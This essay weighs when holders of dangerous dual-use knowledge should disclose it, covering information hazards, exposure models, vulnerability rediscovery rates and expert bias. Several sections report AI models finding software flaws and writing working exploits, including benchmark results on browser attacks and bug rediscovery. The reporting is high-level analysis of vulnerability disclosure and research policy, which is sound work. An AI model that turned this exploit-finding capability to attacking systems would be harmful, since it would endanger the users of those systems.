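# Deciding whether to publish dangerous technical knowledge: how the people who hold it can judge better

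## What the decision is and who has to make it

Suppose five researchers confirm a result that could help someone attack a system millions of people depend on, and could also help the people who protect that system. Nobody outside the group knows about it. The researchers have to decide whether to tell anyone and, if so, whom, how much and when.

In 1939, nuclear physicists had to decide whether to publish dangerous knowledge. Virologists, cryptographers, software security researchers and AI developers have faced the same choice since, and their habits differ considerably. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) observe that people who find software flaws tend to publish them, at least after warning the firm that can fix them, while researchers in biosecurity, cryptography and nuclear security tend to be more cautious. Shevlane and Dafoe also warn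 against applying one field's rule to another, as AI researchers had been doing with the habits of computer security.

Knowledge is *dual-use* when it can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends, as a great deal of scientific knowledge can. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) finds no clear line in biology between facts that only help and facts that only harm. Even an account of how a common medicine works might help someone counteract it. Because so much knowledge is dual-use, the label alone does not make a decision hard. *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* (Douglas, 2014) holds that the problem begins when the risk of misuse is serious enough that it is unclear whether a person may go ahead.

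*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an *information hazard* as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The definition excludes falsehoods. A result can be an information hazard and still be worth publishing, because the term covers the possible harm but not the benefits.

The five researchers are the *holders*, the people who know the dangerous result and could disclose it. *Disclosure* means sharing all or part of the result with anyone who is not a holder, whether in a private conversation with one colleague or in a full publication. *Defenders* are those who could use the knowledge to reduce the harm, such as software maintainers or vaccine developers. Much of the difficulty arises because most defenders are usually not holders.

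### What there is to disclose

Five different things can leave the group, and they can leave separately:

- the fact that a result exists, or that a problem people thought hopeless has a solution;
- the result itself, for instance that a particular system has a particular weakness;
- the method, in enough detail for a competent stranger to repeat the work;
- the data, such as measurements or a genetic sequence;
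- a working tool or model, which a person can use without understanding the rest.

Recipients generally need less skill to use the items further down the list. Shevlane and Dafoe give a similar gradation for AI research, from basic insights through code and datasets to trained networks and easy-to-use tools. A paper without code is harder for unskilled attackers and defenders alike to apply. Leaving out the code may also delay misuse less than the researchers hope, since publication often prompts other people to write it. When the AI company OpenAI announced its text-generating model GPT-2 in 2019, it held back the trained weights (the numbers that make the model work) of the larger versions. Two master's students then replicated and published a version, partly to show that holding back was futile.

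People who hold dangerous knowledge can easily underrate how much others learn just from knowing that a result exists. Bostrom separates data hazards, where the danger lies in specifics such as a blueprint, from idea hazards, where a general idea is enough for a well-prepared person to work out the rest. Just demonstrating that a nuclear bomb was possible made it more likely that others would set out to build one and succeed. He adds a third category, the attention hazard. Somebody looking for a way to do harm has an enormous number of options to search through, and a respected expert who points to one of them shortens the search, even if every relevant fact is already public. Lewis and colleagues report that American alarm about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start its own bioweapons programme.

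Saying "we have found something serious but cannot say what" is already a disclosure, and it has its own drawbacks. It may still be the right choice if defenders need the warning and attackers would need much more work to get from the hint to the result.

### A publication cannot be withdrawn

Holders who stay silent this month can still publish next month, but they cannot undo publication. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, points out that a single well-meaning scientist can "irretrievably release" a hazard of this kind. The same limit applies to each item on the list above. For example, a group can announce a result and supply the method a year later, but it cannot take the method back once it has supplied it.

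Joseph Rotblat's case shows both halves of this. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, recount how Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised in 1939 that uranium fission could lead to an explosion of unprecedented power. He resolved to tell no one. When war broke out he changed his mind, fearing a German bomb, and confided in colleagues, which on their account set off the British bomb project. His silence had cost him nothing that he could not reverse. The disclosure was another matter. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the weapon offensively. He left the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, but he could not take back what he had told people. (Whether he was wrong to speak in 1939 is a separate question,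 and Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg leave it open.)

Some invented numbers illustrate the value of waiting. Suppose the five think publication has a 90 per cent chance of doing good worth 20 units and a 10 per cent chance of doing harm worth 100. Publishing today is then worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8, which looks like a reason to go ahead. Suppose instead that they wait three months, which loses 2 units, and by the end know for certain which case they are in. They publish if the news is good and keep quiet if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 20 − 2 = 16, twice as much as publishing today.

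The same sum shows where the argument for waiting gives out. If three months teach the holders nothing and bring no defence nearer, they have paid 2 and are back where they started. If there is a 30 per cent chance that somebody else releases the result in the meantime, the bad case arrives anyway three times in ten, and the plan is worth 13. In general, and still assuming that the wait settles the question, waiting beats publishing at once when

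(1 − *r*) × *p* × *H* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that publication does harm, *H* the size of the harm, *r* the chance that others release the result during the delay, and *c* the cost of the delay. Real holders know none of these four numbers well. But the formula does tell them what they are betting on when they wait, and a group that cannot say what it expects to learn, or what defence it expects to see, has no claim on the 16.

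### What silence costs

The *c* in that formula can be large. If attackers already have the result, every month of silence leaves people exposed to a problem that defenders could have been repairing. Silence can also do irreversible harm, because a treatment that arrives a year late does nothing for the people who died during that year. Ignorance can cause accidents too. In 2001 Australian researchers working on a mouse virus got an unexpectedly dangerous result. Lewis and colleagues report that the Australian government favoured publication largely because another group might otherwise make the same change to a contagious virus without realising what it could produce.

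Secrecy also makes results harder to check, and the clearest case began with researchers trying to be careful. In 2013 they reported a new type of botulinum toxin that, by their tests, existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They asked to publish without putting the genetic sequence in a public database, and the journal agreed on the ground that no antitoxin yet existed. Few other groups could then work on a countermeasure. When other laboratories eventually received strains of the organism, their tests contradicted the original report both on how different the toxin was and on whether antitoxins worked. The researchers had withheld the sequence because of a scientific claim that withholding it made harder to test. Lewis and colleagues say only that the decision "may have increased risk", which seems about right for one case in which nobody came to harm. Still, any group of five that has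 checked a result only among themselves has reason to worry about making a similar mistake.

Shevlane and Dafoe analyse only security, and say that their analysis should be only one input to the decision, because publication also contributes to economic growth, quality of life and civilian control over research. A disclosure that helps attackers somewhat more than defenders could therefore still be right on the whole. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) agrees with advocates of open access that restricting knowledge concentrates power in the hands of those who hold it, but doubts that openness favours defence against biological risks.

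The holders also can't count on the secret staying secret. Rotblat correctly assumed in 1939 that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. Secrets leak too, and a visible attempt to suppress one can draw more attention to it. Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it.

People can cite the risk of misuse to hide a commercial motive for secrecy. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) noted that AI researchers who held results back at the time usually did so to protect intellectual property, and asked anyone who restricts publication on safety grounds to state their reasons publicly so that others can judge them. People keeping a secret can disclose their reasons only in part, which makes it more important to write them down when they make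 the decision.

### Why the holders usually have to decide

At first, only the holders know that the dangerous knowledge exists. This matters more because the law seldom determines what they should do with it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites two American statutes that restrict publication. The Atomic Energy Act makes information about nuclear weapons design secret by default, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 allows the government to block publication of patent applications on national security grounds. Neither statute covers researchers who work on something other than nuclear weapons and don't apply for a patent.

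For most other research, American policy has followed a 1985 Reagan administration directive. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* describes it as a choice between open publication and classification "and nothing in between", and classification is hardly practical for work already done in an open laboratory. Export control is a possible third route, which the Dutch government tried in the dispute over the H5N1 bird flu papers. As of 2018, according to Lewis and colleagues, the American policy on dual-use biology applied only to seven kinds of experiment on certain listed organisms. Anyone with a government contract or a security clearance may be under much tighter rules and needs to find that out before doing anything else.

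Outside reviewers cannot review work they have not heard of. Esvelt says scientists keep their plans to themselves partly for fear that a rival will publish first, so the experts who might have suggested a safer way to get the same benefit learn of the work when everyone else does. He wants review to start before the experiment. It is too late for the five researchers to do that, and asking for advice now would itself be a disclosure.

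Douglas argues against "scientific isolationism", the view that scientists may decide what to pursue or publish without weighing its likely uses. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Manhattan Project's scientific work, came close to it when he said that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". Douglas compares science with other trades. Most people think that a firm selling chemicals that buyers could turn into illegal drugs should consider who is buying, even though the firm intends no harm and somebody else would commit the crime. Knowledge is also a tool with good and bad uses, so anyone who wants to exempt it needs to justify the exemption. The best justification he finds is a division of labour, in which scientists discover things and other people worry about the uses, and he thinks even that supports only a very weak form of the view. It would in any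 case fit the five poorly, because nobody else knows what they know, so nobody else could weigh its uses.

Academic freedom does not help them either, because it is an argument about what the state may forbid. As Douglas notes, it gives no guidance to a scientist who is already free to publish.

Other people may gain a say once they know about the work. Employers can require internal review. Before releasing *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), its researchers took guidance through a university process and informed several Canadian government bodies. Funders can attach conditions to their grants. *Between Scylla and Charybdis* quotes British funders, including the Medical Research Council and the Wellcome Trust, on the need for researchers to identify and report work of potential concern. Editors can ask for changes or refuse a paper, though *One Study, Two Paths* reported in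 2012 that only 7.7 per cent of the 155 life-science journals that answered a survey had a written policy for such papers. Governments can classify or prosecute in the few areas where they have the power. Elsewhere they can advise holders who consult them, as the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026 about weaknesses in internet cryptography.

In nearly all of these cases, one of the people who hold the knowledge has to speak up first, but being first to know something is a poor qualification for judging how dangerous it is. *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons* points out that it is hard to tell how a piece of knowledge might help an attacker without unusual insight into the attacker's thinking and plans. Specialists in another field are unlikely to have that insight.

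### The order of the work

The five can begin before they tell anyone. They estimate what attackers and defenders could do after disclosure that they cannot do already. They correct that estimate for the mistakes that people in their position tend to make, including those caused by pride in the result or fear of it. Next they allow for everyone else who could publish, whether a dissenting member of the group or a stranger who has found the same thing. Once they have done this, it makes sense to settle who should decide, since the people who made the discovery may not be the best judges of it, and to agree on how the group will deliberate and hold its members to the outcome. They then choose which outsiders to bring in, which requires a limited disclosure. They decide the form and date of any wider release last, when they know what they are trying to protect and from whom.

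## Estimating what publication would change

The five researchers compare what would happen if they published with what would happen if they kept quiet, and count only the harm and protection that would differ between the two. They need to know who could use the result to cause harm, what those people lack now, and how much sooner publication would supply it. They need to know the same things about defenders, and to guess how long a defence would take to build and to reach the people it protects.

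Shevlane and Dafoe split these questions into factors that a group can consider one at a time. They wrote mainly for AI researchers, but their framework also applies to other fields.

### What attackers would gain

Shevlane and Dafoe use "counterfactual possession" to mean that an attacker would get the knowledge even if its holders kept it to themselves. The attacker might discover it independently, get it from other attackers, or read it in somebody else's paper. The more likely this is, the less publication changes.

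It also matters whether attackers could use what they read. Some never read research papers or couldn't understand them. Some results contain everything a person needs to do harm, while others are useless without expensive equipment and a lot of background knowledge. Defensive work can help attackers too, since anyone who reads the design of a detector learns what it looks for.

Publication would help three hypothetical attackers by very different amounts. An intelligence agency employs people as good as the five and would find the flaw on its own in about a year, so publication saves it a year at most. A criminal gang can follow a technical paper but could never have written this one, so it gains nearly everything. An untrained teenager gains nothing from the paper but would gain a great deal from a finished tool. The gang is in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone" because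 it can apply the knowledge but not discover it. The zone also includes quite sophisticated attackers if only a handful of people in the world could have made the discovery, and it includes the teenager if the group releases working code.

Holders who say that "serious attackers could do this anyway" are usually thinking of the agency. Shevlane and Dafoe want them to consider all wrongdoers, not just the most capable. They add that many people who can rebuild a program from a paper would never have had the idea themselves.

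More contentiously, they think researchers should leave out the argument that another group will publish the same thing soon, and ask instead "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is understandable, because if ten groups each publish because the other nine will, the knowledge gets out and no group thinks it made any difference. But it is an odd way to make a forecast, because if a rival's paper is coming out on Friday, attackers will have the result then anyway. The five can include the rival's likely publication date in their estimate and ask separately whether they could defend their rule if everyone followed it.

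### What defenders would gain

For defenders too, the first question is whether they would have found the knowledge without help. A large technology company with its own research staff may already have it. Some disclosures help defenders only by warning them of a danger, and a warning is more useful when many other things could go wrong. Learning which of a thousand possible weaknesses in a system is real helps a lot, but if a technology has one obvious misuse, defenders already know about it.

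The next questions are how many more people would work on a solution and whether one exists. Could a superficial change remove the weakness, or is it part of how the system works? Can defenders detect an attack, and would detection stop it or deter anyone? The last question is how difficult and expensive the solution would be to spread. The owner of a website can change its code once for everybody, but replacing the locks on every office building takes millions of separate decisions.

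The benefit of publication depends on all of these factors together. A warning protects people only if a fix is possible and they install it. A group that has thought hard about how many experts would rush to help, but not about who would install the resulting fix, may have overlooked the factor that most limits the benefit.

Shevlane and Dafoe recommend making a separate estimate for each form of release, and judging a line of research by what it will lead to. One objection to holding back GPT-2 was that its text was hard to steer, so propagandists would have little use for it. Later models began to remove that limitation.

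### Why software flaws are a special case

Publishing a software flaw often helps defence because nearly every factor favours disclosure. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. New flaws also appear constantly and are easier to find than scientific discoveries, so attackers may well find a given flaw without help. Shevlane and Dafoe consider this a reasonable case for disclosure, at least after the software's maker has had time to prepare a patch.

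In biology, publication often does little for defenders because no solution exists. Decades after HIV was discovered, nobody had a vaccine for it, and a paper that helped someone make a comparably difficult virus would give vaccine developers very little to work with. The same framework can favour publishing where scientists could develop a treatment reasonably quickly, so the field matters less than whether somebody can build the defence.

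Publishing a flaw in a lock may not get it fixed, even when a fix exists. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key and its lock. Owners could have removed the risk completely by giving up master keys, but they found them useful, and somebody would have had to change the locks by hand. Locksmiths called the researcher, who came from computer security, irresponsible.

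Nuclear engineering is the extreme case of knowledge that helps attackers more than defenders. If someone had published the details of uranium enrichment in the 1960s, India and Pakistan would have become better able to destroy each other's cities without becoming better able to protect their own.

AI research fell somewhere between these in 2020. Shevlane and Dafoe expected much of its misuse to exploit ordinary social habits, as when criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and no software update can change that. Detectors might help, but attackers can train against them, and checking every call would mean listening to every call. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do security more harm than good in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing computer security research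 would.

### An illustration: a year in the open or two in secret

The factors say which way each consideration pushes but not how hard. A small model helps with that. All its inputs are invented.

Suppose a fix takes two years if a few people work on it in secret, and one year if the group publishes the flaw and everyone can help. Publication exposes everyone for that year. Silence exposes nobody unless an attacker finds the flaw, and then the exposure lasts until the secret fix is ready. Let attackers rediscover it at a constant rate *r* a year. (This *r* is a yearly rate, whereas in the earlier formula for waiting it was a probability.) Rediscovery at time *t* leaves 2 − *t* years of exposure, and averaging over all the possible times gives

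expected exposure under silence = 2 − (1 − e^(−2*r*)) / *r*

| Rediscovery rate *r*, per year | Chance of rediscovery within two years | Expected exposure under silence | Exposure after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 11% | 0.12 years | 1 year |
| 0.7 | 75% | 0.92 years | 1 year |
| 0.8 | 80% | 1.00 years | 1 year |
| 1 | 86% | 1.14 years | 1 year |

The policies do equally well near *r* = 0.8. Silence does slightly better even when rediscovery is a good deal more likely than not, because a late rediscovery causes only a short exposure.

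The break-even point also depends on how long the secret fix takes. If it takes three months, and publication would cut that to six weeks, attackers would have to find the flaw at a rate of more than about 6.4 times a year for publication to be the better choice. This is the main argument for giving a software maker a few months' private warning. If publication would not speed up the fix at all, no rediscovery rate would justify it by this calculation.

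Publication doesn't always speed up a fix. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a few people discussing a flaw in private are less likely to find the best fix, because they may miss valid uses of the code and can test less. But if only one engineer understands the code, publication won't help her fix it faster.

The model leaves out quite a lot:

- **Severity.** A year's exposure of holiday photographs counts the same as a year's exposure of hospital equipment. Multiplying both sides by the severity doesn't move the break-even point, but it does raise the price of getting the other inputs wrong.
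- **Uneven attackers.** Publication arms everyone, while rediscovery may arm one careful group. If that group does a tenth as much harm per year, silence can never cost more than 0.2 on this scale, and publication loses at every value of *r*. It can also go the other way, since a spy agency with two undisturbed years might do more damage than a crowd of amateurs whom everyone is expecting.
- **Leaks.** A constant leak rate simply adds to *r*. At *r* = 0.7, a leak rate of 0.1 a year is enough to reach break-even, and every extra person working on the secret fix pushes it up.
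- **Attackers who already know.** If the five think it 47 per cent likely that attackers have the flaw today, the policies break even at *r* = 0.06.
- **Users who don't install the fix.** The model's clock stops when the fix is ready. Real exposure continues until people install it, under either policy.

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, Rescorla (2005) built a fuller model of the life of a flaw to ask whether looking for flaws was worthwhile. Any such model needs a rediscovery rate, which researchers have found hard to measure.

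### Rediscovery rates before AI

Two studies published in 2017 are still the usual sources. Their estimates differ by a factor of two or more, largely because they counted different things.

In the RAND Corporation report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied a private collection of more than 200 "zero-day" flaws, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker, and checked whether each had since become public. About 5.7 per cent became public over a year, and fewer than 1 per cent over 90 days. The flaws lasted 6.9 years on average. According to The Intercept (2017), about a quarter survived less than 18 months and another quarter a decade or longer, and the RAND researchers found nothing that predicted which would last. Severe flaws did not disappear any faster than minor ones.

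Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the collection was small and possibly unusual, and that it could show only when a flaw became public. A government keeping a flaw secret worries about a rival agency that finds it and keeps quiet too, and nobody can count those cases. People in the trade also disputed the number. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, put the average life nearer one year, with a maximum of three. In the model above that disagreement would decide the question. If a flaw's life could end only through rediscovery, a 6.9-year average would mean a rate of about 0.14 and a one-year average a rate of 1, and those fall on opposite sides of break-even. (Some flaws disappear through ordinary software upgrades, so both figures are too high as rediscovery rates.)

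In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used public and internal bug records instead. They collected 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android phone system and the encryption library OpenSSL. At least two parties had independently reported 340 of them, or 12.7 per cent. The rate was 21.9 per cent for Android, 14 for Firefox, 10.8 for Chrome and 3.5 for OpenSSL, where only two of the 57 flaws were duplicates.

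Those figures are probably too low. Once a patch is out, people have little reason to report the same flaw again, so later discoveries mostly go uncounted, and criminals don't report the flaws they find. The records are also incomplete. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, had been in the code for years when two teams found it within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them. An earlier version of the study gave figures that were too high, because some of Chrome's "duplicates" came from Google's own testing software reporting a flaw twice. The researchers checked the records by hand and lowered their figures.

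The timing of rediscovery matters at least as much as the total. Within a month of the first report, a second party had reported 6.9 per cent of flaws in Chrome and 13.9 per cent in Android. If rediscovery continued at that pace all year, the rates would be about 0.86 and 1.8, both above break-even in the illustration. The pace drops after the first month, partly because the easy flaws are rediscovered first and partly because rediscoveries are no longer counted once a flaw is patched. The data aren't enough to separate the two effects. The model's constant rate therefore describes a newly discovered flaw poorly. If someone has just found a flaw with a popular method, the risk of rediscovery is higher in the next four weeks than in any later month.

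### What AI has changed

All of that describes flaws that people found by hand or with the testing tools of the time. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, compared the demonstrated abilities of AI systems against more than 300,000 public records of software flaws. By August 2025, an AI system working without human help was about as accurate as an expert, in that nearly all the flaws it reported were genuine. By October 2026, a model that anyone can download had done the same.

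Freely available models lag restricted ones by only a short time. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic limited its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners because it was good at finding software flaws. Four months later the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM 5.3 for anyone to download. When Anthropic compared the two models on a benchmark of browser flaws, GLM 5.3 produced complete working attacks in 12 per cent of 410 attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Mythos Preview.

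The number of published flaws rose from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. Among the records that credit a finder, 70 per cent of the credits in 2026 went to people who had never been credited before. This looks like the effect of AI, but Lbath and colleagues are cautious about attributing it to AI because under 3 per cent of the year's records name an AI system as the finder and most name no tool.

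There is less evidence on rediscovery itself. In May 2026 the developers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, adopted a rule that people should treat flaws found with AI as already public. Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use* quotes the reason, which is that such flaws "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day." According to Tom's Hardware, Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, complained that people running the same tools on the same code had made the private security list "almost entirely unmanageable". In October 2026, according to Lbath and colleagues, three parties reported the same flaw in the web language PHP within six weeks, and somebody tried to exploit it before the agreed period of secrecy had ended.

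None of this gives a yearly rate comparable to the 2017 figures. The PHP case is known because three parties found the same flaw, and nobody hears about flaws that only one person has found. But maintainers who regularly see same-day duplicates are facing a rate higher than 0.06. For a flaw that a standard model finds when someone runs it on the code, the five would do better to assume several rediscoveries a year. For a result that required a new idea, the older figures may still be more accurate, at least until the models improve.

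They can test which kind they have. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) reports such a test on six flaws linked to Mythos Preview, with three attempts per model at each flaw. GPT-5.5 found the target in 5 of 18 attempts, covering three of the six flaws, and Claude Opus 4.7 found it in 1 of 18. The five could run the same trial on their own result, preferably with a model on their own machines, since sending the code to a commercial service is itself a small disclosure. They would learn a lot if a model rediscovered the result, but less if none did, because the next model may be only months away and might succeed.

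The same data suggest that patching has always been somewhat slower than Shevlane and Dafoe describe. At the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes flaws to software makers, the median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. AI has found far more flaws without shortening that wait. A lot depends on who receives the report, though. Chrome's developers fixed the reports that named an AI system in 16 to 26 days. Outside maintainers fixed 5 to 26 per cent of the reports that finders sent in bulk, and 58 to 94 per cent of those selected with care. The programmes differ in other ways, so the selection may not explain all of the gap. Installation is slow too. One study that Lbath and colleagues cite found that a patch can take more than six months to reach 90 per cent of the machines in large organisations.

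Attackers don't seem to have sped up yet. For flaws that attackers used within 90 days of publication, the median time from publication to the attack's listing in the American government's catalogue has been two to five days in every year since 2022. Demonstrations suggest attackers could go faster, since Mythos Preview wrote working browser attacks from public patches within hours. Lbath and colleagues say that defenders may be keeping up or attackers may not have adopted the tools at scale, and that the records can't show which. A group deciding today should probably not assume that defenders are keeping up.

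Shevlane and Dafoe's factors still apply well, but several of the conditions that made software the easy case have changed. Attackers are now more likely to find a flaw without help, which favours disclosure. They also need less skill to exploit a published flaw, which favours withholding the details. More of the delay now comes from repairing flaws and installing the fixes, and publishing helps least at these stages if maintainers already have more reports than they can read.

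The distinction they drew between AI and software has also become less clear. A model that finds flaws in code threatens software, which they considered the easiest kind of system to patch. But each patch removes one flaw, and the model can still find others just as well, so deciding whether to release it is closer to the biological case.

### What the bare news gives away

Announcing a flaw without giving details still discloses information, and in the exposure model it can lead to more exposure than either silence or full publication. Suppose the five say only that a serious flaw exists in a certain product, and people start looking for it, which raises *r* from 0.06 to 1. Outsiders can't help with a fix, so it still takes two years, and expected exposure rises from 0.12 years to 1.14.

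News that an approach works leads others to pursue it because it raises their estimate of the chance of success. A rival laboratory might give an approach a 10 per cent chance of working and be unwilling to spend a year on anything below 30 per cent. If someone else announces success, even without revealing the method, the laboratory raises its estimate to nearly 100 per cent and starts the project.

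*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) provides some measure of the attention hazard, in which a hint about where to look shortens the search. The researchers took 95 flaws that their company's AI system had found in eight well-known projects. They gave cheap AI models the source code and told them which files to examine, typically about 900 lines in all, but nothing about the flaw. The best model found 65 of the 95 in four passes. Three inexpensive models sharing twelve passes found 70 for $66 in total, or under a dollar per flaw.

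That is very little money for finding a flaw from only a file name. There are reasons to discount the result. The company, AISLE, sells this kind of analysis, and an AI system had already found every flaw in the set, so harder ones are missing. The models also produced several reports for each real match, and somebody has to read those. With some background on the code, the median model found 81 per cent of the flaws in JavaScript but only 31 per cent of those in C, the language of much of the internet's basic software. Still, a group that plans to name only the affected component should assume that, for some kinds of code, it is giving away most of the secret.

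One disclosure may also lead people to related flaws. *X.js* (2026), a study of flaws in packages for the programming platform Node.js, counted how often a new advisory concerned a type of flaw that developers had already patched in the same package. Through 2024, such advisories made up at most 10 per cent of each year's total. In 2026 they made up 45 per cent, and among AI agents and tools the median time to the next advisory was 11 days. Researchers may be reading one advisory and searching nearby, they may be scanning everything with AI, or developers may be writing more flawed code with AI's help. The counts don't distinguish between these explanations. Herr and colleagues had already suggested in 2017 that Chrome's open bug tracker might prompt people to look for related flaws.

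### Mistaking findable for known

People are most likely to stop estimating early when they think "It's already public," which can mean several things. The Linux rule provoked an argument about this. In the kernel mailing list's *Documentation* thread, one developer proposed that any security flaw found by AI should count as public. Another replied that this was true only in theory. He or she argued that anyone could find such a flaw, but that this had always been true of flaws in open code, and that announcing one immediately would draw attention to it.

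The history of software mostly supports the second developer's view. A quarter of the flaws in RAND's collection survived for about a decade or longer. From July to October 2026, in software where Lbath and colleagues could date the code, people reported severe flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025. Those flaws were in products that millions of people used, some of them in code that anyone could read, yet nobody had reported them for ten years. Even the Linux rule includes some of this caution, since people who report a flaw publicly are supposed to withhold the working demonstration and say only that they have one.

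Holders also make the opposite mistake of thinking something is secret when it isn't. When a software maker ships a patch without explaining it, anyone able to compare the old code with the new can find the flaw. That used to take a specialist, but researchers have since shown GLM 5.3 developing attacks on six releases of Firefox using only what was public on the day of each release.

So the five should ask who has the result rather than whether it is public. For each group of attackers on their list, they can write down whether its members have read the relevant facts, whether they have put them together, and whether they know that the combination works. When a fact is in an obscure thesis, all three may be true of the intelligence agency and none of the criminal gang. If most groups could find out but probably haven't, publication would still change a great deal.

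## Where the holders' own estimates go wrong

A small error in these estimates can reverse the decision. In the earlier example, the five favoured publishing because they thought harm was only 10 per cent likely. With the same stakes, publishing stops being worthwhile at about 17 per cent, so the five have to tell a 10 per cent risk from a 17 per cent one. They know more about the result than anyone else, but that helps with only part of the estimate, because the risk also depends on the plans of people they have never met.

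### When intuition deserves trust

For much of their careers, Gary Klein studied experts with good intuitions, such as fire crew commanders, and Daniel Kahneman showed how often professionals' intuitions are wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), they report that they expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Both treat intuition as recognition, in which a cue reminds a person of something learned earlier that supplies the answer. This works when the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and the person has had enough practice and feedback to learn them.

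Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expert judgement is real but appears only under conditions that researchers can specify. Nurses who care for sick newborns have both reliable cues and plenty of practice, and some could spot a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. Stock traders get plenty of practice but have no reliable cues, since any public information that predicted a share's price would already be reflected in it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' long-term political forecasts and found that they were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

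Decisions about publishing dangerous results meet neither condition well. The cases are few and unlike one another, and the consequences of publishing may depend on whether one particular person reads the paper. Feedback is slow or never comes. *Biosecurity in Emerging Life Sciences Technologies, a Canadian Public Health Perspective* notes that in almost all cases the real risks and benefits of dual-use research have yet to appear. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* cites a report that the US National Institutes of Health had never judged, in retrospect, that the funding or publication of research it supported was improper. That could mean that every decision was right, or that nobody could tell which ones were wrong.

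Some invented numbers show how little a quiet decade teaches. Suppose the five give even odds that results like theirs are dangerous. If they are, each publication has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a visible attack within ten years, and if they aren't, it has none. After *n* publications and no attacks, the chance that such results are dangerous is

0.95^*n* / (1 + 0.95^*n*)

Suppose a scientist thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a line of work is dangerous, and that if it is, each publication has a 5 per cent chance of causing visible harm. One publication without visible harm should lower the scientist's estimate that the work is dangerous to 48.7 per cent. Ten should lower it only to 37 per cent, but by then most scientists would feel quite sure that their work was safe.

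Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he spread the disease and his hunches came true. Holders who keep a result secret can be misled in a milder way. When no harm follows, they credit the secrecy and lean towards it the next time, although publishing might have caused no harm either.

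Most professionals are expert at some of their tasks and not at others, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". An auditor may be very good with accounts receivable and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. The five can probably trust their view of whether the weakness is real, but predicting whether a criminal gang would bother to exploit it, or how soon hospitals would install a fix, takes different expertise. Beside each number in their estimate, they could write the name of anyone in the group who has made that kind of forecast before and learned how it turned out, though most of the numbers about attackers will have no name beside them.

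The five can estimate some of those numbers without intuition. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human forecasts, mostly by clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas, and the formulas were more accurate in almost every one. Public records going back many years show how long software makers take to fix reported flaws, and the five should use those records even if one of them has a strong feeling about this particular company.

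Feeling sure of an estimate is poor evidence that it is right. According to Kahneman and Klein, people grow confident when their information is consistent, even if it is poor, so a little evidence that repeats itself can convince them. People also swap a hard question for an easier one without noticing. When asked to guess the university grades of a student who could read fluently at four, most people think of grades about as impressive as the early reading. A scientist asked how much a result would help an attacker may likewise judge how clever it is or how long it took to get, and so overlook a dull result that could give the attacker the one thing they lacked.

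### What surveys of scientists have found

The National Academies' *Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* (2009) reports a survey that 10,000 American life scientists were invited to take and 1,570 completed. Their estimates of the chance that dual-use research would help somebody commit bioterrorism within five years ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, with a median of 10 and an average of 28. The five face a different question, but in their example a 10 per cent risk would favour publishing and a 28 per cent risk would favour silence.

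Scientists who did dual-use work gave nearly the same average estimate as those who didn't, as one would expect if people learn nothing about terrorists from the work. A few people, 29 in all, gave impossible answers, rating an attack in the United States as more likely than an attack anywhere in the world.

In 2009, 16 per cent of survey respondents who were doing research at the time considered it dual-use. Eighty-two respondents were doing at least one of the seven kinds of experiment that an American advisory board had said might need special review, and 30 per cent of them did not consider their work dual-use. Some of them may have been right, because the board meant its list only to identify work for a first look.

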